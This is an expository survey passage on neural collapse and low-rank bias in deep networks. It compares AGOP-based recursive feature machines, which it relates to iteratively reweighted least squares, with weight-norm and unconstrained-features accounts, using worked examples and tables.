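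This is good evidence for the causal claim about Deep RFM because, apart from normalizing each example, a layer applies only two operations to the data, and the measurement separates them. The evidence is also stronger than the theory behind it, because the experiments violate the theorem's assumptions in more than one way. A map with 1,024 or 4,096 features cannot produce a full-rank Gram matrix for 50,000 images, so a linear function is not guaranteed to fit all the labels at any layer. Large networks do routinely have more features than data points, as Beaglehole and colleagues note, but their Deep RFM does not. Collapse happens anyway, presumably because the nonlinear kernel can interpolate the labels without a linear fit, and because examples that have already moved closer together need fewer dimensions to separate.

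Collapsing the training classes also requires much less than learning the right features. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) compares recursive feature machines with a different layer-by-layer procedure, which applies a label-weighted filter directly to the current representation without first fitting a predictor. On artificial tasks in which the label depends on hidden intermediate features, its analysis suggests that Deep RFM would face a bottleneck at on the order of $d^{2q}$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension and $q$ is an exponent that depends on the task. With $d = 100$ and $q = 2$, that is about a hundred million examples. In the one-step argument, by contrast, the classes collapse for any set of linearly independent examples, even the four in the worked example.

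## How gradient reweighting produces low-rank solutions

Class collapse concerns where the training examples end up, while low rank is a property of the weights. For linear models, reweighting by the AGOP provably leads to low rank. In 2024, Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the kernel machines in the recursive feature machine with linear predictors. The resulting method, lin-RFM, is a classical algorithm for finding low-rank matrices, written in different variables.

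### The linear recursive feature machine

The task is to recover an unknown matrix $Y$ from a limited number of measurements. One example is filling in a table of film ratings, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, when most cells are empty. If a few tastes explain all the ratings, the full table has low rank, and that may be enough to fill in the gaps. Measurement $i$ gives the number $y_i = \langle A_i, Y\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries in $Y$ and a known matrix $A_i$. Filling in the ratings table is a matrix completion problem, in which each $A_i$ has a 1 in one observed cell and zeros elsewhere.

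The predictor is $f(A) = \langle AM, W\rangle$, where $M$ reweights the data and $W$ holds the coefficients. Starting from $M = I$, lin-RFM repeats two steps:

1. Among all $W$ that satisfy $\langle A_i M, W\rangle = y_i$ for every $i$, choose the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor, raise it to a power $\alpha$, and use the result as the new $M$.

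Since $M$ is symmetric, $\langle AM, W\rangle = \langle A, WM\rangle$, so the predictor is linear in $A$ with coefficient matrix $Z = WM$. The same $M$ reweights every row of $A$, so the AGOP averages over rows as well as examples. The gradient with respect to row $j$ of $A$ is row $j$ of $Z$, so the AGOP is $Z^\top Z$ up to a constant factor. The second step therefore sets $M = (Z^\top Z)^\alpha$.

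The power $\alpha$ describes the matrix that multiplies the data, while the exponent $s$ in the neural feature ansatz describes $W^\top W$, which is quadratic in $W$, so $\alpha = s/2$. The two usual choices, $s = 1/2$ and $s = 1$, correspond to $\alpha = 1/4$ and $\alpha = 1/2$.

### An older algorithm in different variables

Adding a small constant $\epsilon$ to the eigenvalues of the AGOP keeps $M$ invertible. One can then substitute $W = ZM^{-1}$ and drop $W$ altogether. Leaving out $\epsilon$ for readability, each round becomes

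$$Z_{t+1} = \arg\min_Z\ \operatorname{tr}\!\left(Z\,(Z_t^\top Z_t)^{-2\alpha}\,Z^\top\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle A_i, Z\rangle = y_i \text{ for all } i.$$

This is a least-squares problem with a weighted penalty. The less the previous solution used a direction, the more the next solution is penalized for using it.

Statisticians had long used the same device under the name iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS). Suppose the aim is to minimize a sum of terms $|z|^p$ with $p$ below 2, which is hard to do directly. Each term equals $|z|^{p-2}\cdot z^2$. If one fixes the first factor at its value from the previous round, what remains is an ordinary weighted sum of squares with an explicit solution. For matrices, the fixed factor is $(Z_t^\top Z_t)^{p/2-1}$. It coincides with the weight in lin-RFM when $p/2 - 1 = -2\alpha$, that is, when

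$$p = 2 - 4\alpha.$$

Fornasier, Rauhut and Ward (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery via Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares Minimization*, had worked out the case $p = 1$ without reference to gradients or neural networks. They started from the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and rewrote it as $\operatorname{tr}[(XX^\top)^{-1/2}XX^\top]$. When the method succeeds, some singular values shrink toward zero, and the weights $(XX^\top)^{-1/2}$ grow without limit. They therefore raised every small singular value to a floor $\epsilon$ before computing the weights, and lowered the floor over the iterations. In lin-RFM the matrix $M$ multiplies the data, so the update needs no inverse for $p$ between 0 and 1.

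### The penalty on singular values

The rewritten update shows where the loop can stop. At a fixed point, $Z_{t+1} = Z_t = Z$. The condition for $Z$ to solve the weighted least-squares problem is that $2Z(Z^\top Z + \epsilon I)^{-2\alpha}$ is a linear combination of the measurement matrices $A_i$. Up to the factor 2, that expression is also the gradient of

$$\sum_j \psi(\sigma_j(Z)), \qquad \psi(r) = \int_0^r \frac{u}{(u^2+\epsilon)^{2\alpha}}\,du,$$

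where $\sigma_j(Z)$ are the singular values. The fixed points of lin-RFM are therefore the critical points of this penalty among the matrices that fit the measurements. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove it for any positive, continuous function of the AGOP, not only for powers.

As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the penalty for $\alpha$ below $1/2$ becomes proportional to $\sum_j \sigma_j^{2-4\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1/2$ the integral gives a logarithm instead, and the terms $\log(\sigma_j^2 + \epsilon)$ sum to the log-determinant of $Z^\top Z + \epsilon I$. The table compares the penalties on two matrices whose singular values have the same sum, a rank-two matrix with singular values (1, 1) and a rank-one matrix with (2, 0).

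| $\alpha$ | Penalty per singular value | Linear network with the same penalty | Total for (1, 1) | Total for (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reweighting) | $\sigma^2$ | one layer | 2 | 4 |
| 1/4 | $\sigma$ (nuclear norm) | two layers | 2 | 2 |
| 1/3 | $\sigma^{2/3}$ | three layers | 2 | 1.59 |
| 1/2 | $\log(\sigma^2 + 0.01)$ | no finite depth | 0.02 | −3.22 |

Without reweighting, the least-squares fit favours solutions spread over many directions. The nuclear norm is the same for these two matrices, and larger powers favour the rank-one matrix increasingly strongly.

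The column on networks comes from a short calculation. A linear network with $L$ layers multiplies $L$ weight matrices together. To produce a singular value $\sigma$ with the smallest sum of squared weights, every layer contributes $\sigma^{1/L}$, and the sum is $L\sigma^{2/L}$. Minimizing the squared weights among networks that fit the data therefore minimizes the sum of $\sigma^{2/L}$ over the singular values of the product. Setting $2/L = 2 - 4\alpha$ gives $L = 1/(1-2\alpha)$, which is 3 for $\alpha = 1/3$. For linear models with a matching depth, the AGOP and weight-norm accounts thus give the same penalty, so finding a low-rank solution cannot distinguish between them.

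### An example with two unknowns

Suppose the unknown matrix is diagonal, with entries $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the only measurement is $2z_1 + z_2 = 2$. The matrix's singular values are $|z_1|$ and $|z_2|$, so it has rank one when either is zero. The off-diagonal entries stay at zero throughout the loop. The first fit, with $M = I$, is $(z_1, z_2) = (0.8, 0.4)$, the point on the measurement line closest to the origin.

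Each later round minimizes the sum of the squares of the new $z_1$ and $z_2$, each divided by the old value to the power $4\alpha$. For positive values, solving this problem gives a rule for the ratio $r = z_2/z_1$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{4\alpha}.$$

| Round | $\alpha = 1/4$ | Ratio | $\alpha = 1/2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.5 |
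| Second | (0.889, 0.222) | 0.25 | (0.941, 0.118) | 0.125 |
| Third | (0.941, 0.118) | 0.125 | (0.996, 0.008) | 0.008 |

Each round halves the ratio when $\alpha = 1/4$. When $\alpha = 1/2$, each round squares the ratio and then halves it, so the number of leading zeros roughly doubles. Both sequences approach (1, 0), which has rank one. The measurement gives $z_1$ twice the effect of $z_2$, so the first fit uses $z_1$ more, and the loop amplifies that difference.

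Below $\alpha = 1/4$, the amplification stalls, so the reweighting weakens $z_2$ but never removes it. With $\alpha = 1/8$, the rule is $r_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{r}/2$, and the ratio settles at 0.25, which gives the point (0.889, 0.222). The corresponding penalty is $\sigma^{3/2}$, which is flat at zero, so a small second singular value adds almost nothing to it.

Larger powers converge faster, but the solution they reach depends more on the first fit. With $\alpha = 1/2$, a loop that starts at a ratio $z_2/z_1$ of exactly 2 stays at (0.5, 1). This is a critical point of the log-determinant penalty, but it is the worst positive solution on the line because it maximizes the product $z_1z_2$. Smaller ratios lead to (1, 0), and larger ones lead to (0, 2). For $\alpha = 1/3$ the dividing ratio is 8. For $\alpha = 1/4$ there is no dividing ratio, and every start with nonzero $z_1$ leads to (1, 0),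 the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

The constant $\epsilon$ changes the result slightly. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loop stops at about (0.9975, 0.005), a full-rank matrix with one tiny singular value. The fixed-point theorem requires $\epsilon > 0$, though $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, so the theorem supports only approximately low-rank solutions. In the matrix-completion experiments, setting $\epsilon$ to zero did not change the performance.

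### Convergence and recovery

Identifying the fixed points of lin-RFM doesn't show that it converges, or that it converges to the desired matrix. For $\alpha$ between $1/4$ and $1/2$, existing proofs that IRLS converges also apply to lin-RFM. Fornasier and colleagues prove that their $p = 1$ version of IRLS recovers the desired matrix under a restricted isometry condition, which requires the measurements to approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Random Gaussian measurements satisfy this condition with high probability, and the number required grows in proportion to the rank times the larger dimension of the matrix.

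Matrix completion violates the condition. A matrix whose only nonzero entry lies in an unobserved cell has rank one, yet all its measurements are zero. Nuclear-norm minimization can still provably recover a low-rank matrix if its singular vectors are spread over many rows and columns. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, the same for lin-RFM with $\epsilon = 0$.

They do analyse small cases with $\alpha = 1$, where the penalty is proportional to $-1/\sigma^2$ and $p$ is negative. Take the 3 × 3 matrix of ones, with only its first row and first column observed. Minimizing the nuclear norm fills each of the four missing cells with 1/2. The result has rank two and a nuclear norm of 2.83, compared with 3 for the matrix of ones. Lin-RFM's estimates instead approach 1, the correct answer. With $\alpha = 1/2$, each update changes a missing cell's estimate from $x$ to $(1 +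 2x)/3$, so the estimates run 0, 0.33, 0.56, 0.70 and so on. With $\alpha = 1$ they rise faster at first, from 0 to 0.45 and then 0.68.

Lin-RFM can also diverge. In the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ ? & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the determinant is 1 whatever the missing entry is, so no completion has rank one. With $\alpha = 1$, and an initial $M$ with nonzero off-diagonal entries, the missing entry grows without bound. At a value of 10 the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099, so relative to its own size the matrix comes ever closer to rank one. Razin and Cohen had found earlier that deep linear networks with small initial weights also push this entry toward infinity under gradient descent. The nuclear norm is smallest when the entry is zero, so neither procedure is minimizing it. The example is awkward for accounts that describe the preferences of gradient descent as the minimization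 of some norm of the matrix.

### Matrix-completion experiments

To compare the methods, Radhakrishnan and colleagues generated random square matrices with 100 or 200 rows and ranks of 5, 10 and 15, scaled so that the average squared entry was one. They revealed some entries and measured the error on the rest. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 has 975 degrees of freedom, so recovering it requires at least about that many of its 10,000 entries. A method succeeded if its mean squared error was below 0.001 in all five random draws.

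Lin-RFM with $\alpha = 1/2$ needed the fewest observed entries, up to thousands fewer than nuclear-norm minimization or three-layer linear networks trained by a variant of gradient descent, depending on the matrix's size and rank. It kept this advantage when the observed entries contained noise.

Lin-RFM is faster because with $\alpha = 1/2$ it needs only $M^2 = Z^\top Z$, so matrix multiplication replaces the singular value decomposition. For matrix completion, the fit also splits into a separate small problem for each row. On a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix of rank 10 with one million visible entries (4% of the total), lin-RFM reached the target error in 559 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 1,779 seconds for a three-layer linear network and 5,095 seconds for a two-layer one.

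The comparison is limited because Radhakrishnan and colleagues searched over seven strengths of the ridge penalty in their implementation but took the networks' width, initialization and optimizer from an earlier paper. The best power also depends on the problem. In sparse linear regression, where the unknown vector has 5 to 15 nonzero entries out of 1,000 or 2,000, $\alpha = 1/4$ matched the standard method of minimizing the sum of the entries' absolute values, and these two recovered the vector best. Larger powers may have done worse because they can lock in an early mistake, as the example with two unknowns suggests.

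### Linear networks and the neural feature ansatz

Lin-RFM applies the AGOP explicitly. For ordinary linear networks trained by gradient descent, the same paper proves that the weights satisfy the neural feature ansatz exactly, under three conditions: the loss is the squared error, the steps are infinitely small (gradient flow), and the layers start balanced. At every moment of training, layer $\ell$ of $L$ then satisfies

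$$W_\ell^\top W_\ell = \left(\text{AGOP}_\ell\right)^{1/(L-\ell+1)},$$

where the gradients run with respect to that layer's input. In a three-layer network the exponents are 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

The proof uses a quantity that gradient flow conserves. Adjacent weight matrices are multiplied together in the network, which relates their gradients so that $W_\ell W_\ell^\top - W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}$ stays constant. If the layers start balanced, this difference is zero throughout training, so $W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} = W_\ell W_\ell^\top$. The AGOP at layer $\ell$ is the nested product $W_\ell^\top \cdots W_L^\top W_L \cdots W_\ell$, and repeatedly using this equality to replace the innermost pair turns it into $(W_\ell^\top W_\ell)^{L-\ell+1}$.

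This identity also explains the powers in the table of penalties. The first $L-1$ layers of a balanced network together stretch the data by the AGOP to the power $(L-1)/(2L)$, which is 1/4 for two layers and 1/3 for three. The last layer therefore receives data reweighted exactly as in lin-RFM. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to build a deep version of lin-RFM, which trains only the last layer and sets the others from their AGOPs. With two reweighting layers and powers 1/6 and 1/4, its fixed points have the $\sigma^{2/3}$ penalty of a three-layer network.

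Under the theorem, a balanced network satisfies the ansatz before training as well as after it, so the identity does not show that the AGOP shaped the weights. If the network has only one output, exact balance is an even stronger assumption, because it forces every layer to have rank one from the start.

Randomly initialized networks are not balanced, and without weight decay, gradient flow preserves the imbalance. Tansley and colleagues prove that under weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the imbalance decays as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.1, it falls to 1% after roughly 23,000 steps. In one of their experiments, on a network with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between $W_1^\top W_1$ and the fifth root of the AGOP rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after. Most of the apparent agreement therefore existed before training, and the rest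 appeared under weight decay, which the rival explanation mainly relies on.

The two accounts also match imperfectly because a linear network has the penalty $\sigma^{2/L}$ only if training finds the smallest weights that fit, which gradient descent does not always do. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a study in which deep linear networks with diagonal weights, trained from a random start with small steps, reached solutions less sparse than minimizing the sum of absolute values would give.

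### Nonlinear kernels

With a nonlinear predictor, the gradient varies from point to point, so the AGOP is no longer $Z^\top Z$ and the derivation above fails. Results for kernel machines use different arguments.

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, analyse a version that weights each input coordinate by the average squared slope of the fitted predictor along that coordinate. This keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP. Their method is exactly IRLS if it uses a linear kernel and omits two steps, drawing fresh data each round and normalizing the weights.

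In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the inputs are lists of 200 values, each +1 or −1, and the label is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2x_3$ plus noise. Ordinary kernel regression predicts poorly even with 40,000 examples, but its slopes identify the three relevant coordinates with only about 24. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that the slopes can be accurate for the low-degree part of the function even when the predictions are not. One round of reweighting then recovers the whole function as the dimension grows, provided that every relevant coordinate matters in the low-degree part.

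Harder functions need more rounds. For $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$, the first fit finds $x_1$ and $x_2$, and later rounds find $x_3$ and $x_4$. In an experiment with 500 input variables, about 270 examples were enough to find all four. The theorem covers functions whose terms can be ordered so that each adds only a few new variables. The sample size it requires grows with the largest number of variables added in a single step. Reweighting by slopes can only strengthen a signal that an early fit has already picked up. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ on its own adds all three variables at once, and with 500 input variables the theorem requires more than five million examples.

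The proofs assume Gaussian or uniformly random inputs and fresh data in every round. The method adds a small positive constant to every weight, so it recovers the function without making the irrelevant weights exactly zero.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models*, do obtain exact low rank, by studying an objective instead of a loop. They choose a matrix $U$ and a kernel predictor $f$ together to minimize

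$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f(UX))^2\right] + \lambda\|f\|_H^2,$$

where $\|f\|_H$ is the kernel norm of the predictor, and nothing penalizes $U$. This is essentially the joint problem that Beaglehole and colleagues relaxed in their argument that collapse is the best choice of kernel. In a numerical test with 300 examples and 50 inputs, the label depended on only two linear combinations of the inputs. For many values of $\lambda$, the minimizing $U$ usually had rank two or less.

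Suppose the label depends on the input only through a subspace $S$. Chen and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the probability that every global minimizer has rank at most $\dim(S)$ approaches one. For small enough $\lambda$, the rank equals $\dim(S)$.

The objective depends on $U$ only through $\Sigma = U^\top U$. The key property, called sharpness, is that the objective rises at least linearly as $\Sigma$ acquires a component outside $S$. Suppose a component of size $u \geq 0$ raises the population objective by $u$, and sampling error changes this increase to $u - 0.1u$. The minimum is still at exactly $u = 0$. If the increase were $u^2$, the same error of $-0.1u$ would move the minimum to $u = 0.05$, and the estimated matrix would have extra rank, even if the extra singular values were small.

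The result requires the inputs to have a continuous distribution and the part of the input outside $S$ to be independent of the part inside, possibly after an invertible linear change of coordinates. Any non-degenerate Gaussian distribution meets both conditions. The kernel must also be smooth at distance zero, which excludes the Laplace kernel used in most recursive feature machines.

The theorem also excludes linear predictors, because with a linear $f$, doubling $U$ and halving the coefficients of $f$ leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the penalty by four. Repeating this drives the penalty toward zero and removes any pressure toward low rank. With a Gaussian kernel, by contrast, scaling up $U$ pushes all inputs so far apart that the predictor can no longer generalize from one to another. In lin-RFM, the AGOP update prevents the penalty from vanishing by setting the scale of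 $M$ from the last fit.

*A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) studies the same kind of joint problem but restricts $U$ to rescaling individual coordinates. Neither result shows that the recursive feature machine reaches these minimizers. Chen and colleagues note that the AGOP update does not come from an explicit objective, and they leave open how it relates to the objective they study.

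### Deep nonlinear networks

The proofs for linear networks do not carry over to deep nonlinear ones. A ReLU between two layers weakens the conservation law, so gradient flow preserves only one number per neuron, the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights, which does not determine $W^\top W$. Tansley and colleagues extend their theorem to a stack of linear layers below a nonlinear one, but only for the AGOP of the stack's own output. They also give a small ReLU network that does not satisfy the ansatz for any exponent.

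For deep nonlinear networks, the low rank of the weights and their agreement with the AGOP are both empirical observations, and norm-based theories offer another derivation of the low rank. Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that the appearance of classical sparse-recovery algorithms is "unlikely to be a fortuitous coincidence" and provides substantial evidence that the AGOP mechanism is a major part of feature learning in deep networks. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the AGOP of a linear predictor is $Z^\top Z$, so any scheme that reweights directions by how much the last solution used them will be a form of IRLS. The correspondence shows that AGOP reweighting can produce low rank, given a large enough power, but it is little evidence that gradient descent in a nonlinear network performs such a reweighting. Matching eigenvectors would not settle that question either, since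 in the two-variable example $\alpha = 1/8$ ranks the directions correctly and still leaves the matrix with rank two.

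## The case for weight norms and optimality conditions

Many weight settings fit the training data, and weight decay favours those with the smallest sum of squared weights. If these settings have collapsed features and low-rank matrices, weight decay can explain both without any layer reweighting its input by the AGOP. Most theories of neural collapse take this approach, using models that leave out most of the network.

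### The unconstrained features model

Mixon, Parshall and Pi proposed the unconstrained features model in 2020. A very flexible network can place its training examples almost anywhere in feature space, so the model drops every layer before the last and optimizes the feature vectors directly, as if they were weights. Let the columns of $H$ be the feature vectors of the $N$ training examples, the columns of $Y$ their labels, and $W$ the weight matrix of the last layer. With squared error, the problem is

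$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac{1}{2N}\|WH - Y\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2.$$

The penalty on $H$ stands in for weight decay on the missing layers, and it makes the features within each class identical at the optimum. When $W$ is fixed, each feature vector $h$ appears only in its own squared error and its own penalty. Examples in the same class have the same label, so they share the same minimization problem, and the penalty makes that problem strictly convex, so it has exactly one solution. For example, if the classifier uses only the first coordinate, the features (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) give the same output as their mean, (1, 0), but each has a squared length of 1.25 rather than 1. Without the penalty, the second coordinate could take any value.

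The penalty on $W$ keeps the features of different classes apart. If two classes have feature vectors of length one that meet at an angle $\theta$, a classifier that outputs exactly (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other has a squared norm of at least $2/\sin^2\theta$. This minimum is 2 at 90 degrees, 2.67 at 60 degrees and 8 at 30 degrees, so perpendicular feature vectors need the smallest weights.

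Among all $W$ and $H$ with a given product $Z$, the smallest total penalty is $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ times the nuclear norm of $Z$, which is the sum of its singular values. For any number of classes $K$, with $n$ examples in each, $Y$ has $K$ singular values, all equal to $\sqrt n$, and the penalty lowers each of them by the same amount. The best $Z$ is therefore a scaled-down copy of $Y$, and the best $H$ has perpendicular class means of equal length. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which falls as the correct class's score rises relative to the others, the optimal means form the simplex frame instead.

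### Several layers

This model covers only the last layer, but collapse also appears in earlier layers of real networks. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert, 2023) keeps the last $L$ weight matrices, with a ReLU $\sigma$ between them, and treats the features $H_1$ that enter the first one as free variables. Each later layer receives $H_{l+1} = \sigma(W_lH_l)$, and the output is $W_LH_L$. The objective is again the squared error plus a penalty on each $W_l$, with strength $\lambda_{W_l}$, and on $H_1$, with strength $\lambda_{H_1}$.

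For two classes, they proved that every optimal solution shows deep neural collapse, however large $L$ is, as long as

$$n\,\lambda_{H_1}\lambda_{W_1}\cdots\lambda_{W_L} < \frac{(L-1)^{L-1}}{2^{L+1}L^{2L}}.$$

Above this limit, the best solution sets everything to zero. With three weight matrices, 5,000 examples per class and one common $\lambda$, the limit is about 0.016. A typical weight decay for image classifiers is 0.0005, well below that.

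The proof optimizes the weight matrices one at a time, starting from the last. After each step, the remaining cost depends on the features only through their singular values. With two classes there are two singular values, and the cost splits into two identical problems, one for each. Each problem has a unique solution, so the singular values are equal. This makes the two class means perpendicular and equal in length.

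To check that a real network can produce the features the model assumes, Súkeník and colleagues trained the deep model to full collapse, attached its frozen layers to an untrained ResNet20, and trained only the ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Attaching the untrained network destroyed the collapse, and training restored it. A ResNet20 can evidently produce such features on real images, but the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training leads to them because of the weight penalty.

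### Fewer directions than classes

With more than two classes, the norm argument counts against full collapse. Perpendicular vectors are linearly independent, so $K$ perpendicular class means need $K$ directions, or $K-1$ after centring. Each direction adds to the weight norm of every layer, so a deep network can reduce its total norm by using fewer directions.

*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) studies a setting where this is easy to count. The model has $L$ linear layers on top of free features and is trained with cross-entropy, with the same penalty on the layers and the features. As in the linear networks discussed earlier, $L+1$ matrices then share each singular value $\sigma$ of the output scores, and the penalty for it is proportional to $\sigma^{2/(L+1)}$.

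Here are three ways to score ten classes, each scaled so that the correct class leads every other class by at least 1. Full collapse gives the correct class 0.9 and every other class −0.1, and the score matrix has nine nonzero singular values, each equal to 1. A second way sorts the classes into five pairs and gives the correct class 1, its partner −1 and the other eight classes 0, which takes five singular values of 2. A third places the classes at equal intervals on a circle and uses inner products as scores, which takes only two singular values, each about 26.2.

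| Weight matrices $L$ | Full collapse, rank 9 | Five pairs, rank 5 | Circle, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

The pairs fit the labels at least as well as full collapse does, because every wrong class scores at least 1 below the correct class and one scores 2 below. With two or more weight matrices and enough classes, the pairs also have a lower penalty. Garrod and Keating prove that full collapse cannot be a global minimum with at least six classes and two weight matrices, or with at least four classes and three or more weight matrices. The count reproduces these thresholds for even numbers of classes. For example, with four classes and two weight matrices, the count is 3 for full collapse and 3.17 for two pairs, but a third weight matrix lowers the count for the pairs to 2.83. They also prove that as $L$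 grows, with a penalty strength that shrinks faster than $1/L$, all but at most two singular values of the normalized optimal output vanish at least exponentially fast.

Squared error is stricter because the output must approximate the labels, which have rank $K$. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, found that the last ReLU can raise a lower rank to $K$. Their construction for ten classes identifies each class with a pair of items out of five. The class mean has equal positive entries at its two items and zeros elsewhere, so ten class means fit into five dimensions. Before the last ReLU, each class has a neuron that puts weight −1 on the two items of its class and +1 on the other three. Up to scale, the neuron outputs −2 for its own class, 0 for the six classes that share one item with it, and 2 for the three classes that share none. The ReLU replaces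 −2 with 0, which raises the rank of the table of outputs from 5 to 10, and the last weight matrix can then recover the labels.

For squared error with ReLU layers, they prove that this kind of solution has a lower loss than full collapse whenever there are at least six classes and four weight matrices, or at least ten classes and three. With $K$ classes and $L$ weight matrices, the ratio of its loss to that of full collapse is of order $K^{(3-L)/(2(L+1))}$. The bound on this ratio halves each time the number of classes grows 64-fold with five weight matrices, or 1,024-fold with four. In their numerical experiments with four weight matrices, full collapse was suboptimal from three classes upward.

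The problem affects only the arrangement of the class means. Within-class collapse also reduces the number of directions used, and the same paper proves that it remains optimal at the last layer for any number of classes and layers.

Gradient descent does find solutions with lower training loss than full collapse. In the deep model with ten classes and four weight matrices, the intermediate layers of these solutions had ranks between 5 and 8. Súkeník and colleagues then trained a ResNet20 with a five-layer fully connected head and standard weight decay on all weights. The classes collapsed in every layer, and the class means in the head's third layer had rank 5 to 7 on MNIST and 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10. These runs used strong weight decay, 0.04 on MNIST and 0.08 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the rank fell below ten only when the decay was high.

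If full collapse isn't optimal, something else must explain why it appears so often. Garrod and Keating show that, under a weak penalty, some fully collapsed solutions are critical points with no direction of negative curvature, so gradient descent can settle there. They also count the free parameters that can vary without changing a given output. As the layers widen, the ratio of this count for full collapse to the count for a rank-$r$ solution tends to $(K-1)/r$, or 1.8 for ten classes and five pairs. In wide networks, the set of fully collapsed solutions therefore has more dimensions than the set of low-rank ones. In their experiments, and in those of Súkeník and colleagues, collapse did become more likely with width. Garrod and Keating present the counting argument as a heuristic, and it doesn't show that gradient descent lands on solutions in proportion to their dimension.

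This weakens the simplest version of the norm account, in which small weights explain every part of deep neural collapse. But it also gives the norm account a prediction that Deep RFM lacks. The Deep RFM theorem leads to $K$ perpendicular class means, so it does not explain a rank of 5 to 7 with ten classes, or why the rank would fall as weight decay grows.

### Why weight decay lowers the rank

The rank of the weight matrices themselves has a short derivation. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, start from the condition that training has stopped at a point where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero. The same condition underlies FACT, the identity that Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive for $W^\top W$. With the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W_l\|_F^2$, it reads

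$$W_l = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_{W_l}\mathcal{L}_0 = -\frac{1}{\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^N \delta_i\, z_i^\top,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss without the penalty, $z_i$ is the input to layer $l$ for example $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the slope of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output before the nonlinearity.

Each term in the sum is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one, but a sum over 50,000 images could still have full rank. If all images in a class enter the layer as the same vector, they also leave it as the same vector, and because they share a label, their slopes are the same too. The sum then has only ten distinct terms, one per class, so $W_l$ has rank at most ten. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, at least 502 singular values must be zero.

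Real collapse is never perfect, so Zangrando and colleagues bound the error. Let $V_j$ be the average squared distance of the examples from the centres of their clusters at some earlier layer $j$, for the best division into at most $K$ clusters and with the labels counted as extra coordinates. At any stationary point,

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(Z)\le K}\|W_l - Z\|_F \le \frac{M}{\lambda}\,V_j,$$

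where $M$ bounds a second derivative of the gradient. Deviations from the centre of a cluster cancel to first order, which is why the bound involves squared distances, so halving the spread at fixed $M$ and $\lambda$ divides the bound by four. The bound loosens as $\lambda$ shrinks and is empty without weight decay.

Four-layer networks were trained on artificial data with ten Gaussian clusters, across a grid of cluster widths and weight decays. At every weight decay, the weight matrices had essentially rank ten once the clusters were tight enough.

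The theorem concerns stationary points, so it applies only once training comes close to one. It also assumes the clustering, so it explains why collapse in one layer leads to low rank in later layers, but not why the collapse occurs. The bound also allows ranks below $K$, which is consistent with the low-loss solutions of the deep model.

### Collapse without weight decay

Neural collapse also occurs in networks trained without any penalty, and the norm account has to find a preference for small weights in gradient descent itself. Cross-entropy provides one. Once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss a little further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. In the unconstrained features model, an earlier result by Ji and colleagues shows that this direction satisfies the first-order optimality conditions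 of the problem

$$\min_{W,H}\ \tfrac12\|W\|_F^2 + \tfrac12\|H\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_c - w_{c'})^\top h_{ic} \ge 1 \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } c' \ne c,$$

where $h_{ic}$ is the feature vector of example $i$ of class $c$ and $w_c$ holds the weights for the score of class $c$. The constraint requires the correct class to lead every other class by at least 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are the collapsed ones, so a preference for small norms appears although nobody added a penalty.

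Saddle points also satisfy first-order conditions, so that result leaves open whether training reaches collapse. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved that it does when the number of classes is a power of two and the initial weights belong to a special family built from matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1. With eight or more classes, training from some starting points first moves the weights away from collapse by the natural measures of distance, and from some it stays near a saddle point for arbitrarily long. According to the same paper, the usual small random initialization steers the weights away from these cases.

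Squared error behaves differently. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) studied regression, where the targets are numbers instead of classes. As the analogue of within-class spread, it measured the share of feature variance outside the top $t$ directions, where $t$ is the number of target values per example. It also measured whether the features align with the targets, whether the weights' input directions match the directions the features occupy, and whether a linear fit on the features predicts nearly as well as the whole network.

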